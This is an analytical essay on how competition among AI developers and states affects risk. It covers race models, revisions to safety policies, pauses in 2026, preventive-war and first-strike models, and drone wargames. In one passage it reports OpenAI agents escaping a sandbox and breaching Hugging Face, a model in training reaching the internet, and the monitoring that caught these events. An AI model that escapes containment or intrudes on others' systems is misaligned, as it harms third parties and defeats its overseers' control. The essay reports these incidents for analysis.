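Now suppose the laggard catches up and learns to build a version that is just as effective but has only a 2% risk of disaster. If more powerful designs are too risky for it to deploy, the danger from its next attempt falls from 20% to 2%. But if losing the race is only 0.2 times as bad as a disaster, catching up raises the risk. The laggard used to wait because its technology was too risky, and the leader could wait because it expected to win. Once they are level, waiting leaves each with an even chance of losing, which is an expected harm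 of 0.1 on a scale where a disaster is 1. Deploying the 2% version has an expected harm of only about 0.07, with 0.02 from the risk of disaster and the rest from the 48% chance that nothing happens and the even race continues. So both deploy, and the risk of disaster rises from zero to nearly 3% from their first attempts alone.

Stafford and colleagues find the same pattern in the full model when the safer version's risk is low enough and the riskier version's is intermediate. The pattern depends on enmity multiplied by the chance that a basic version settles the race. When this value is very low, nobody deploys early. In a middle range, a tie is more dangerous than a gap, and above that range it is less dangerous.

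They also show that making a technology safer can make disaster more likely. In one of their examples with low enmity, both states always use their most powerful version if its risk of disaster is below about 17% per attempt. Above about 20%, they can settle on much more cautious behaviour. Cutting the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore raise the chance that the race ends in disaster, although larger cuts would eventually lower it again.

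The two models lead to different advice about diffusion because they rest on different assumptions about what a follower learns. A developer that catches up by doing its own research may learn how its model fails. One that catches up by distillation may gain much of the performance without that understanding, which would make it the dangerous kind of capable laggard. It also matters whom developers fear losing to. Losing a few customers to another company is far less bad than a disaster, but a chief executive who thinks a hostile government might win could see losing the race as nearly as bad as one.

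### What the safety policies say about rivals

Developers have put some of this reasoning in writing. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to lower its safeguards in an area if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that the other developer has done this. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer".

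If two developers both had this clause and followed it, that last condition would stop either from using the clause to become less safe than the other, so they couldn't lower each other's safety step by step. A third developer without such a clause would have to lower its safety first. The clause would then let the other two lower theirs until they were only slightly safer than the least careful company in the field.

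Anthropic changed its *Responsible Scaling Policy* more sharply. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that, under the earlier version, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0 of the policy (2026) took effect in February. It replaced that promise with plans that the company expects to carry out whatever others do, and with recommendations for the whole industry that it "cannot commit to following" alone.

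An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* describes two cases in which the company will still delay. If it has a highly capable model and no close competitor, it will hold back as needed to make a strong case that the risk is contained, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". It will also delay if all its close competitors can show that they have contained the risk and Anthropic can't yet do the same. This second promise is a conditional commitment, which applies only if others also hold back, and it would suit an assurance game. Neither promise covers a close race with at least one careless competitor, the situation in which the 2013 model predicts the most danger. Version 3.4 of the policy (2026), in force since July, still has an appendix on competitors.

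Anthropic argues that if one company paused while others went ahead, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. This argument fails in the 2013 model. If five teams know nothing about anyone's capability and one drops out, the risk falls from 80% to 75%, because each remaining team has one fewer rival. Anthropic's argument holds only if the company that drops out is safer than the ones that stay, which the model rules out by making all teams alike. Anthropic may well be safer than its rivals, but every developer has a reason to believe this about itself.

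The change was also smaller than it looked from outside. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by an Anthropic author who takes significant responsibility for the change, says that earlier versions of the policy always allowed the company to revise key commitments if others did not adopt similar ones. The post also says that it was easy to mistake the commitments for a binding promise, and that this was Anthropic's fault.

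These documents show that two leading developers want the freedom to respond to rivals. They are weaker evidence that rivals led them to take any particular risk. A company that simply found its old promises burdensome could give the same explanation, and Anthropic wrote in February that the situation it was preparing for had not yet arisen.

### What it costs to refuse a customer

Developers can also show restraint by refusing to sell for certain purposes, as Anthropic has tried to do with the US military. According to City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI*, the company had limited the use of its model for autonomous weapons and some kinds of surveillance, while rivals had signed broader agreements with the Pentagon. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was due to discuss the permitted uses with defence officials in February 2026. By November, a headline linked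 from Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* mentioned a "Pentagon blacklist" and reported that Anthropic had expanded its business with the rest of the government through a new agreement with the GSA, which does much of the federal government's purchasing.

This is consistent with a customer punishing a supplier it could replace, but it doesn't establish that the limits caused the blacklisting or show how much revenue Anthropic lost.

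Suppose a contract is worth $100 million and four developers could fulfil it. A developer that refuses loses the $100 million, and the customer gets what it wanted from one of the other three. If no other developer could do the work, refusing would cost the same $100 million, but it would either prevent the use or put the developer in a strong position to negotiate limits. As the capability spreads, refusing therefore costs the developer the same amount but loses most of its effect. A developer may still refuse because it does not want to take part, or because it values the opinion of its staff and other customers.

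### The pauses of 2026

Rivalry still leaves developers some choice. OpenAI stopped work for safety several times in 2026 while other developers carried on. In July its agents broke out of a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports, the company said it could not rule out that a different model, Astra, had reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks in its framework. It paused all work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.

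OpenAI also paused some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president of research and safety, said staff could not continue until their training runs met the new requirements, however long that took, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

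More stoppages followed. On 20 September a model in training reached the internet through a fault in a network setting. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, OpenAI cites GPT-6.1 Astra as a model it held back to allow more time to meet the company's safety standards. OpenAI admits that the new requirements slow its releases.

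On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report published by WPXI. He said no specific incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would lose half of it in a six-week delay. Smaller-scale research continues in the meantime, according to *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026) in the Brazilian magazine Exame.

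*Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary from Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see when training starts. Anthropic also released new models in September and November, so the delay affected a project that was not yet earning money. But the commentary accepts that the delay happened. Anthropic had already told investors, in an October filing before its stock-market listing, that it had recently postponed a training run for more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. Anthropic also warned in the filing that safety measures could slow its progress "relative to competitors" and cost it revenue.

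An earlier delay fits Anthropic's written policy better than the November one. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. The February policy obliges the company to wait when it has a significant lead. If rivals are as close as Amodei says, the November delay goes further than the policy requires.

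These pauses don't show that competition had no effect. The race models predict that developers take more risk than they would without rivals, and a company that pauses for two weeks can still be taking that extra risk. Faster progress can also outweigh a pause. The research group METR, which Anthropic had invited to look at its internal data, estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a year with a complete six-week stoppage would still bring as much progress as 92 weeks at the old pace.

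A developer can also show restraint while still selling its model. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, which it rates "critical" in cybersecurity, to a small group of vetted customers on 5 November. Limiting access reduces the number of people who could misuse the model and sacrifices less revenue than shelving it.

### Did pausing become cheaper than carrying on?

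A self-interested developer will still pause if its expected cost from an accident is high enough. Suppose a six-week delay costs it $300 million in lost business, and a serious incident would cost it $5 billion in customers, lawsuits and new restrictions. The delay is worthwhile for the developer if it lowers the chance of such an incident by more than six percentage points. If the incident would also cost other people $45 billion, the delay is worthwhile for society as a whole above 0.6 points. The threshold for society is actually lower, because much of the business the developer loses would go to its rivals. A self-interested company would therefore skip pauses that lower the risk by between 0.6 and six points, even though the public would want them.

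An incident can raise a company's estimate of the danger past the level at which it will pause. The timing of OpenAI's pauses fits this, since they followed a breach and then an escape. The company told Business Today that the breach had shown its safety assumptions were not strong enough, although it also described its changes as part of a wider tightening of standards. On this reading, the pauses are consistent with rivalry. OpenAI's rivals had not slowed down, but the company now thought carrying on was more dangerous than it had believed.

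The evidence on liability is weaker. Fear of lawsuits may have influenced the decisions to pause, but the reports on them don't mention it. The clearest legal pressure is on what companies tell investors. It mainly encourages companies to be honest about delays, and gives them less reason to delay.

The effect of reputation on a company's value is hard to separate from other influences. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day Amodei announced the delay, so investors do not seem to have treated it as a serious loss. But Tech Trenches notes that the company was also joining several global share indexes at that day's close, which forced index funds to buy its shares. If safety attracts customers and investors, a developer has a private reason for caution that neither race model includes. However, customers can reward caution only if they can check it, which they couldn't do in this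 case.

### Calls to slow down together

In a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei asked the whole industry to raise capabilities more slowly so that safety measures could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI expressed support, according to Exame.

Agreement of this kind is easy to give, and a secret vote like the hockey players' would be more informative. The details of the second essay, published with the November delay, are better evidence of which game Amodei thinks he is in. He rejected a complete stop as infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He asked for laws that would block the training or release of models above certain capability levels unless safety had improved to match, along with compulsory testing and independent evaluators inside the companies.

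If the leading American developers were in a pure assurance game, they would need only a reliable way to see that the others were holding back, which embedded evaluators might provide. A developer that also asks for legal compulsion presumably expects some company to cheat or stay out even after everyone else has shown restraint, which would make at least part of the problem a collective trap.

One of Amodei's proposals would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to build its successor. Anthropic has started its own experiment with a 14-day wait, which exempts safety work. An American law would not bind Chinese developers, whose models Amodei estimates are rarely more than six to 12 months behind. If the wait delayed every new generation by its full length and Chinese developers kept their pace, three generations would use up six to nine months of the American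 lead. But Chinese developers might also slow down, since followers that learn partly from the leaders' published methods and outputs would have less to copy.

Unlike Anthropic's earlier offers, the 14-day experiment and the November delay do not depend on what rivals do. In June, Tech Trenches dismissed a slowdown pledge from Anthropic because it applied only if every rival made the same pledge, and one of them never would. That is a fair objection to a conditional commitment with many parties. An unconditional delay avoids this problem, but the company has to decide for itself when to stop.

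### How worried are experts?

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds in late 2025. Between rounds, the experts could read one another's reasons and revise their answers, which is known as the Delphi method. One of the risks was "competitive dynamics", in which developers or states race for advantage and so become more likely to release unsafe systems.

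If organisations and governments carried on as they were, the experts gave competitive dynamics an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, tied with dangerous AI capabilities for the highest on the list. They put the chance of competitive dynamics causing a catastrophe within five years at 16.6% (95% confidence interval 12.0% to 21.6%), compared with 21.5% for dangerous capabilities. "Catastrophic" covered, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so some experts may have been thinking of a financial crash and others of a war.

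The experts estimated that, with practical measures in place, five of the 24 risks would still have a chance of catastrophe above 10%. Competitive dynamics was not one of the five, though no risk fell below 5%. The panel therefore seems to have thought that sensible policy could remove a good part of the danger from racing.

Saeri and colleagues caution that these figures summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. The percentages also can't be added up, because the categories overlap. If a race leads a company to release a model that helps someone build a weapon, an expert could reasonably count the harm under competition, dangerous capabilities or weapons. The panel answered before any of the pauses of 2026.

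### Risk without rivals

An organisation can also become careless without pressure from competitors. Suppose that skipping a safety check leads to an accident one time in 50. A team that skips it ten times has an 82% chance of having no accident. The team will probably conclude that the check was unnecessary, drop it for good and start skipping another. Each step looks reasonable to the people who take it.

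Some incidents seem to have had more to do with ordinary mistakes than with competition. In the Uber crash, investigators found an inadequate safety culture, while the evidence for competitive pressure was weaker. Before July, OpenAI trusted its sandboxes more than it should have, which is an easy mistake to make while they hold. In September, a misconfigured setting in the system that looks up internet addresses let a model onto the internet, an error that gives a developer no competitive advantage.

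Haste can still produce errors of this kind, so the two explanations are hard to separate in a single incident, but they predict different patterns across many incidents. If drift is the main cause, a developer with a long lead should relax its checks about as much as one with a rival close behind, and it should be as careless with internal tools as with products it is hurrying to sell. If rivalry is the main cause, checks should get shorter when competitors catch up and longer when they fall back. Records of how long each developer tested each model, and how large its lead was at the time, would help distinguish the two. Anthropic held Mythos back for months when it had a lead, which fits the rivalry explanation, but two or three cases from one company can't settle the question.

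The explanations also have different remedies. An agreement to slow down would not have corrected the faulty setting in September. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the escape within 15 minutes, and an employee began investigating three minutes later, according to Business Today. When the company replayed the July attack through the same system, the alarm came about 30 minutes after the agents left the sandbox and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. A developer can install such a system without its rivals' consent, but building and testing it takes time, and a developer that believes a rival is close behind may decide it can't spare that time.

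## When does new military technology make states more willing to fight?

States face some of the same pressures as AI developers, but a state can also respond to a rival's progress with force. It may start a war to stop the rival from getting a weapon, or strike first because it expects to lose far more if the rival does. It may also be more willing to fight when machines replace soldiers in dangerous roles. There are simple models of each reason, and in most of them the reason has to be strong before a state gains by fighting. The evidence consists of a few disputed historical cases and some small wargames. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, have considered all of these reasons and think AI is unlikely to cause a major war.

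### Fighting before a rival catches up

A preventive war is one that a state starts to keep a rival from growing stronger. Such wars are puzzling, because fighting destroys things the two sides could have shared, and a rival that expects to grow stronger has a strong reason to offer concessions until then. Bas and Coe (2012), in *Arms Diffusion and War*, explain why concessions may not be enough. In their model, state A has a new weapon and state B is trying to get it. B can offer generous terms today, but A knows that B can't bind itself to honour them once it has the weapon.

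Suppose the two states are dividing something worth 1 a year, such as the revenue from a disputed region. If they fight, the winner takes all of it permanently, and the damage costs each side 0.1 a year from then on. A has a 70% chance of winning now but only a 30% chance once B has the weapon. Fighting now is worth 0.7 − 0.1, or 0.6 a year, to A. If A values each year's income at 90% of the previous year's, the total value of fighting now is 6.

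B can offer A at most the whole 1 every year until B gets the weapon. B will then demand the 0.6 a year it could expect from fighting, which leaves A with 0.4 a year, worth 4 in total. If B has a 10% chance each year of getting the weapon, peace is worth about 7.2 to A, and A doesn't attack. If the chance is 30%, peace is worth about 5.6, and A attacks. A starts to prefer attacking at a chance of about 22%.

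Let *p* and *p*′ be A's chances of winning before and after B gets the weapon, *c* the yearly cost of war to each side, *δ* the weight A puts on next year's income and *λ* the yearly chance that B succeeds. A attacks if

*δλ*(*p* − *p*′ − 2*c*) > (1 − *δ*)(1 − *p* + *c*).

The right-hand side depends on what A gives up by fighting this year, since it gets *p* − *c* instead of 1. The left-hand side depends on how much A's chances fall after the shift, minus the combined cost of war that the two sides avoid by settling. If A's chances fall by less than that cost, A never attacks, however soon B will have the weapon.

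The result also depends on how hard B can bargain once it is armed. In Bas and Coe's model, A enters those talks holding everything and gives up only what B could get by fighting. If B could instead push A down to the 0.2 a year that A would get from a war with an armed B, the condition would become *δλ*(*p* − *p*′) > (1 − *δ*)(1 − *p* + *c*). A would then attack if B's yearly chance of arming were above about 11%.

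In this example, A has the weapon throughout and only B's prospects of getting it change, so A attacks in response to diffusion. Copeland's account of 1914, in which German leaders wanted to fight before Russia grew too strong, has the same structure.

### Would it work against AI?

The gap of several months between American and Chinese models suggests that a rival could match some AI capabilities within a year. If *λ* is close to 1, A attacks in the example whenever B's success would lower A's chance of winning by more than about 24 percentage points. Bas and Coe point out that few inventions have large effects on the balance of power between two states, so such a technology would be exceptional.

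AI might be one of the exceptions, but there are reasons to doubt it. According to the introduction to *AI, China, and the New Risks to U.S. Security*, a Homeland Security News Wire interview with RAND's Matan Chorev, major powers will find it harder than they hoped to turn advantages in AI into geopolitical dominance, because they will still depend on others for resources and markets. In the model, however, leaders act on the shift they expect, which may be much larger than the actual one.

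War might also fail to stop the capability from spreading. In the model, the winner takes everything permanently, so the loser's research no longer matters. A raid on B's data centres would be much less decisive, because B could rebuild them, rent computers abroad or download an open-weight model. Bas and Coe mention limited strikes of this kind, which do less damage than a full war but might need repeating. Fast diffusion therefore makes A more anxious about losing its lead but also makes a limited strike less useful.

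The oldest of Bas and Coe's three historical cases is the Musket Wars, in which the technology spread by trade. In the early nineteenth century, European ships began to call at the northern coast of New Zealand, and the Maori tribes there bought muskets and then attacked tribes further south that had none. The wars went on for almost 30 years and, by some estimates, reduced the Maori population by more than a quarter. Bas and Coe argue that the northern tribes attacked while they still had the advantage because they expected their neighbours to find European traders before long.

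But muskets also made raiding easier by letting attackers kill from a distance, and potatoes, another import, kept well enough to feed long expeditions. A tribe might have raided its neighbours for land and slaves even if it had expected no other tribe ever to get guns. A preventive motive would be easier to establish if the attackers had first targeted the tribes closest to getting muskets, but Bas and Coe don't report whether they did.

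### Waiting, hiding and getting lucky

A rival's chance of success usually grows as its programme advances. Suppose B's chance of getting the weapon is 5% in the first year, 10% in the second, 20% in the third and 30% in each later year. With the other numbers unchanged and B conceding everything in the meantime, A does best to attack at the start of the fourth year. By then there is a 32% chance that B already has the weapon and A has missed its opportunity.

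If state B is developing a new weapon, it can make a preventive attack by its rival, state A, less likely by hiding its progress. If A could follow B's work exactly, it would put off war until B was about to succeed, then attack. If A sees nothing, it has to spread its guesses about when B will succeed over many years, and the danger doesn't look urgent in any one of them. By this reasoning, AI that helps intelligence agencies track foreign weapons programmes could make preventive attacks more likely. Inspections could have the opposite effect if they showed that B was still far from success, but a state that is making rapid progress does not want to invite inspectors.

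Bas and Coe use this version of the model to explain why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union between 1945 and 1949, when only the Americans had nuclear weapons. Officials in the Truman administration seriously considered it. Some historians say a war would have required too many troops and weapons, because the US had demobilised most of its forces and had few bombs. Others stress moral objections to an unprovoked attack. Bas and Coe add that American intelligence expected the first Soviet test by 1953 and thought it unlikely even in 1951 or 1952. The test came in 1949. A government that believes it has years to spare has little reason to prepare for such a war. When the US did rearm after the test, it took only two years.

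They admit that they can't use the model to tell which of these explanations is right, because a country that finds war too expensive and one that thinks it can safely wait behave the same way until the rival's weapon appears.

### War before either side has the weapon

Bas and Coe show that war can break out even before either state has a new military technology. In one of their numerical examples, state A has a 1% chance per period of getting the technology and state B has a 25% chance. A's expected chance of winning falls by about 12 percentage points over the next period alone, so it attacks at once. If either state had already acquired the technology, the two would have stayed at peace.

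Bas and Coe use the Six-Day War of 1967 as an illustration. Israel and Egypt both had nuclear programmes, and Israel's was much further along, so Egypt had reason to attack before Israel succeeded. On one recent reading, Israel mistook Egyptian troop movements for the start of an attack on its reactor at Dimona and struck first. Bas and Coe acknowledge that historians dispute many of the claims behind this reading, and say they want only to explore its logic.

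Bas and Coe chose the three cases to illustrate the model, and each has at least one good rival explanation, so none of them tests it.

The model suggests that a state's willingness to fight over a new technology depends on how well it can foresee the technology's effects. Israel and Egypt had watched other countries acquire nuclear weapons and knew roughly what would change. A state that knows only that *some* new technology is coming should expect a modest effect, because most new technologies have one, and so has little reason to fight. Nobody has yet seen how advanced AI changes a war between great powers, which ought to make states expect a smaller shift in power and find preventive war less attractive. Confident predictions that the first country with advanced AI will dominate the others could undo that restraint, even if they are wrong.

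Bas and Coe also point out an externality of arms competition. Great powers developed firearms and nuclear weapons to compete with one another, and those weapons upset balances of power in other regions when they spread there. A government that funds military AI to keep up with its main rival has no particular reason to consider the wars that the technology might later cause between smaller states.

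### The advantage of striking first

A state that doesn't expect to decline may still attack because it fears its rival will strike first. Suppose it would lose nothing if neither side struck, 100 if its rival struck first, and 100 − *a* if it struck first itself. The amount *a* is its first-strike advantage.

Let *r* be the chance that the rival will attack. The state loses 100*r* on average if it waits and 100 − *a* for certain if it strikes, so striking is better when *r* is greater than 1 − *a*/100. When the advantage *a* is 10, the state would have to think an attack more than 90% likely for striking to be better. When *a* is 40, that threshold falls to 60%.

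In an ordinary year, no government would put the danger near 60%. In a severe crisis it might, especially since each side knows that the other is making the same calculation. This is the assurance game from the example of the two neighbours and their drones, and again it matters who has the technology. If only A gains by striking first, B has no reason to start a war, so A has little to fear from waiting, though it could still attack out of ambition. Once B has the technology too, each state has to worry that the other will strike first out of fear.

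Nuclear powers try to keep *a* small by maintaining a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. They put missiles on submarines and on trucks that move around, so an enemy has to find them before destroying them. Better sensors, and software that combines their data, might make those weapons easier to find.

Geist and Lohn's *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (RAND, 2018) brought this worry to a wide audience. According to ScienceBlog's *By 2040, artificial intelligence could upend nuclear stability*, Geist and Lohn considered AI-controlled doomsday machines unlikely and were more concerned that AI would encourage humans to take apocalyptic risks. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) reports that faster analysis of more data could convince countries that their nuclear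 forces were increasingly vulnerable, which might lead them to take drastic steps.

### How good would the tracking have to be?

Finding most of an enemy's missiles does an attacker little good, because a single survivor can destroy a city. Suppose B has 20 mobile launchers, and A finds each one independently of the others and destroys every one it finds. If A strikes first, it loses nothing if it destroys them all and 90 if even one survives. The last column below shows how likely A must think an attack by B is for striking first to be the better choice.

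| Chance of finding each launcher | Number of launchers | Chance of destroying all | A's expected loss if it strikes | Striking pays if the feared chance of attack exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 | 1% | 89 | 89% |
| 90% | 20 | 12% | 79 | 79% |
| 95% | 20 | 36% | 58 | 58% |
| 99% | 20 | 82% | 16 | 16% |
| 95% | 40 | 13% | 78 | 78% |

Improving the tracking from 80% to 95% has about the same effect as raising *a* from 10 to 40 in the earlier example. The last few percentage points have the largest effect, since going from 95% to 99% lowers the threshold to 16%. But B can undo much of A's progress quite cheaply by doubling the number of launchers, or by using decoys and camouflage to cut A's success rate from 95% to 90%. Either measure raises the threshold to almost 80%.

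The table also overstates the attacker's chances, because it counts every launcher found as destroyed. If a missile takes half an hour to arrive, a truck moving at 40 kilometres an hour can be up to 20 kilometres from where the sensors saw it. A would have to track all 20 trucks continuously and at the same time. Submarines are even harder to track, because seawater absorbs light and most radio waves, and software can't analyse signals that sensors don't pick up.

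In more recent work, RAND also expects hiding to remain possible. A 2026 report, summarised in Homeland Security News Wire's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, finds that AI will help armed forces find targets by quickly combining data from many sensors, but that the other side can respond with countermeasures, including AI that organises sophisticated deception. Edward Geist co-wrote both this report and the 2018 paper. The report's key findings concern warfare in general and give no estimate for submarines or mobile missiles.

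These limits should discourage an attacker more than they reassure its target. A government planning a disarming strike would be risking its cities on a success rate it could never fully test. The target government can't tell how good the tracking is either, so it has to plan for the possibility that the tracking works. According to the World Economic Forum (2018), a system that seems to see everything might convince an adversary that it could lose its ability to retaliate. In the same article, Geist said that AI might make people think they will lose if they hesitate.

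A country in that position doesn't have to strike first, and doing so would gain it almost nothing if its rival's forces are well protected. It is more likely to build more missiles, keep them ready to fire at short notice or hand some launch decisions to machines. Each of these steps raises the risk of an accidental war.

Better surveillance can also calm a crisis. Suppose improved sensors have raised *a* to 42, so that a government gains by striking first if it puts the chance of being attacked above 58%. A government that hears rumours of an attack and puts the chance at 65% would strike. But if the same sensors show the rival's launchers in their garages, it might lower its estimate to 20% and wait. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* argues that most writing on AI and war focuses on risks and ethics and gives less attention to how better information could help states bargain. The combined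 effect depends on whether the sensors do more to expose a rival's weapons or to clarify its intentions, and nobody has measured that.

### Losing a machine instead of a crew

Drones can let a state use force while risking fewer of its own people, so many scholars expect leaders to use force more often. Lin-Greenberg (2022) found in *Wargame of Drones* that drones can also make each incident less dangerous, so more frequent use of force may not make war more likely.

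Lin-Greenberg begins with two events from 2015. In October, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the incident. A month later, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia responded with air strikes on Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. The two incidents differed in other ways too, so he ran a series of wargames in which only the type of aircraft changed.

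He recruited 28 people with military experience and randomly assigned them to seven teams. Each team played the planning staff of a US air operations centre during a crisis between two invented countries, Katunia and the American ally Dakastan. In the scenario, a Katunian missile shoots down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over Dakastan, and the wreckage falls on the Katunian side of the border. Four teams were told that the aircraft was a Predator drone, and the other three that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people on board had died. Each team had 30 minutes to recommend a response.

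None of the four drone teams recommended military strikes, and all three crewed-aircraft teams did. If the type of aircraft had made no difference and three of the seven teams would have recommended strikes regardless, random assignment would have had a 1 in 35 chance of producing this exact split.

The players' discussions help explain the result. Players who had lost a drone joked about sending Katunia a bill, and one team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." But they also worried about looking weak, and they proposed diplomatic protests, fighter escorts or shows of force to deter another attack. The teams that had lost a crew talked about honour and anger as well as deterrence. Two of the three sent forces into Katunia to recover the bodies, although they knew this could widen the conflict.

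Price might explain part of the difference, since an MC-12 costs about $17 million and a Predator about $4 million, but the crewed-aircraft teams never mentioned money. Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 US military officers using a similar scenario and varied what happened to the pilot. Officers chose stronger responses to the loss of a crewed aircraft than of a drone, even when the pilot was rescued. People seem to regard an attack on a crewed aircraft as a more serious act in itself.

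The exercise included only seven games, and all the players had American military backgrounds. Civilian leaders, who usually decide whether to go to war, may care more about public opinion than the players did. Nobody played Katunia, so the games showed how a team would respond to one loss but not how a crisis would develop over several rounds. Lin-Greenberg warns that wargames can't predict the course of a real crisis, and that a state may lose patience after repeated attacks on its drones.

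### More incidents, each less dangerous

Leaders may shoot down more drones if they think nobody will retaliate, and Lin-Greenberg found signs of this in another wargame. States may also send drones where they wouldn't risk a pilot. The overall danger depends on both the number of incidents and the chance that each one escalates.

Suppose crewed patrols lead to two shootdowns a year, each with a 10% chance of starting a wider conflict. The chance of at least one such conflict in a year is 19%. If drones replace the crews and the chance per incident falls to 2%, ten shootdowns a year would make the yearly chance 18%, about the same as before. Twenty would make it 33%. The wargames provide some evidence about the chance per incident but none about how many incidents there will be. Lin-Greenberg cites a count of more than 80 countries that operate aerial drones, so the number of incidents could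 grow a good deal.

The finding is also about a state that loses an unarmed machine. A state whose soldiers die in a drone attack has no obvious reason to be more forgiving just because the attacker risked nobody. MIT SHASS's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* quotes Lin-Greenberg as saying that drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder". States gain ways to hurt or warn each other without killing a crew. They can use these in place of something worse, but a state that would otherwise have done nothing can also be tempted to use them.

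After Iran shot down a $130 million US Navy drone in 2019, President Trump said it would have made a big difference if someone had been on board, and the US responded with a cyberattack. Without the drone, the Navy might have stayed away, or it might have sent a crewed aircraft, which Iran might have shot down or left alone. The drone made the crisis safer only if the Navy would otherwise have sent a crew to the same place.

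Autonomous weapons could change these calculations further, but the evidence is sparse. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026) describes the effect of uncrewed weapons on leaders' readiness to use lethal force as still unclear. Force that is easy to use may also achieve less than leaders hope. According to the summary of Arquilla's essay *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* (2026), air power failed against Iran even with the help of AI. A state that expects an easy victory may end up in a long war it would not have chosen.

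### Why a major war may still be unlikely

Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak of RAND make the most direct case against these fears in *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*, an essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. According to RAND's summary, they examine six routes from AI to war:

- AI gives a state such large military or economic advantages that its leaders see new opportunities for aggression.
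- Leaders attack to stop a rival from gaining such advantages.
- AI lowers the human and material costs of fighting.
- AI causes economic and social upheaval, and leaders try to deflect people's frustration with aggression abroad.
- AI takes military action that nobody intended, through an accident or a loss of control.
- AI advisers give leaders wrong or very hawkish advice.

They conclude that none of these is likely to trigger a major war directly, because AI leaves the existing restraints in place. Leaders tend to manage crises rather than escalate them, nuclear deterrence discourages aggression, and institutions, human oversight and arrangements for handling crises reduce the risk further.

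The models support much of this. Deterrence raises the expected losses from war, and in Bas and Coe's model preventive war makes sense only if the shift in power exceeds the two sides' combined losses from fighting. If each side's losses were 0.3 a year instead of 0.1, A would attack only if B's weapon cut A's 70% chance of winning by more than 67 percentage points, even if B were certain to have the weapon next year. Nuclear war between great powers would cause far greater losses. Deterrence also weakens the appeal of force that puts few of a state's own troops at risk, because retaliation could still destroy the cities of a state that uses drones to protect its pilots.

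It also makes aggression less attractive to the state that AI has strengthened. That state can often get what it wants by threatening war, as B did when it demanded new terms in the example. RAND treats aggression by the rising power as a separate route to war from preventive war, in which the declining power attacks. Leaders who overestimate their advantage, or who think a threat won't be believed, may still fight.

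The argument's weak point is that its reasons are not independent. Deterrence is the main reason to expect that a large shift in power won't lead to war, and it depends on each side being able to retaliate. If AI made it possible to find nearly every missile and submarine, an attacker could expect less retaliation after a first strike, and preventive war would become more attractive. RAND's conclusion is therefore safest if states can still hide their weapons as detection improves, as its researchers expect. It applies less well to states without nuclear weapons, whose wars do less damage to both sides. The Maori tribes had no comparable deterrent, and Egypt and Israel had no finished one in 1967.

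The risk of a major war could also rise enough to matter a great deal while war remained unlikely in any given year. If the yearly chance is 0.5%, the chance over 30 years is about 14%. If AI doubled the yearly chance to 1%, the chance over 30 years would be about 26%. Nobody can estimate such small probabilities well enough to say whether they have doubled, and a long peace is consistent with either figure.

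## What happens when decisions must be made faster?

Time in a crisis lets a government check whether the danger is real. If a rival's faster weapons or software take that time away, the government must act on weaker evidence, accept the risk of waiting, or let machines do more of the work. AI can shorten the time available for a decision, but it can also leave more time to decide by speeding up the analysis. The evidence on which effect will be larger is limited, and includes a near miss in 1983, some experiments on people who rely on machines, and simulated crises in which language models play the leaders.

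### What a second check is worth

Suppose an early-warning sensor monitors for missiles, and 1 in 1,000 of the cases it checks is an attack. The sensor detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm in 1% of the other cases. Out of 100,000 cases, 100 are attacks, and the sensor detects 99 of them. It also gives 999 false alarms, because the other 99,900 cases far outnumber the attacks. Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms are real, so the chance that any one alarm signals an attack is about 9%.

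If a second check that is equally accurate and independent of the sensor is also positive, the chance of attack rises to 91%. If it is negative, the chance falls back to 0.1%, where it stood before the alarm, because conflicting results from two equally accurate instruments cancel out.

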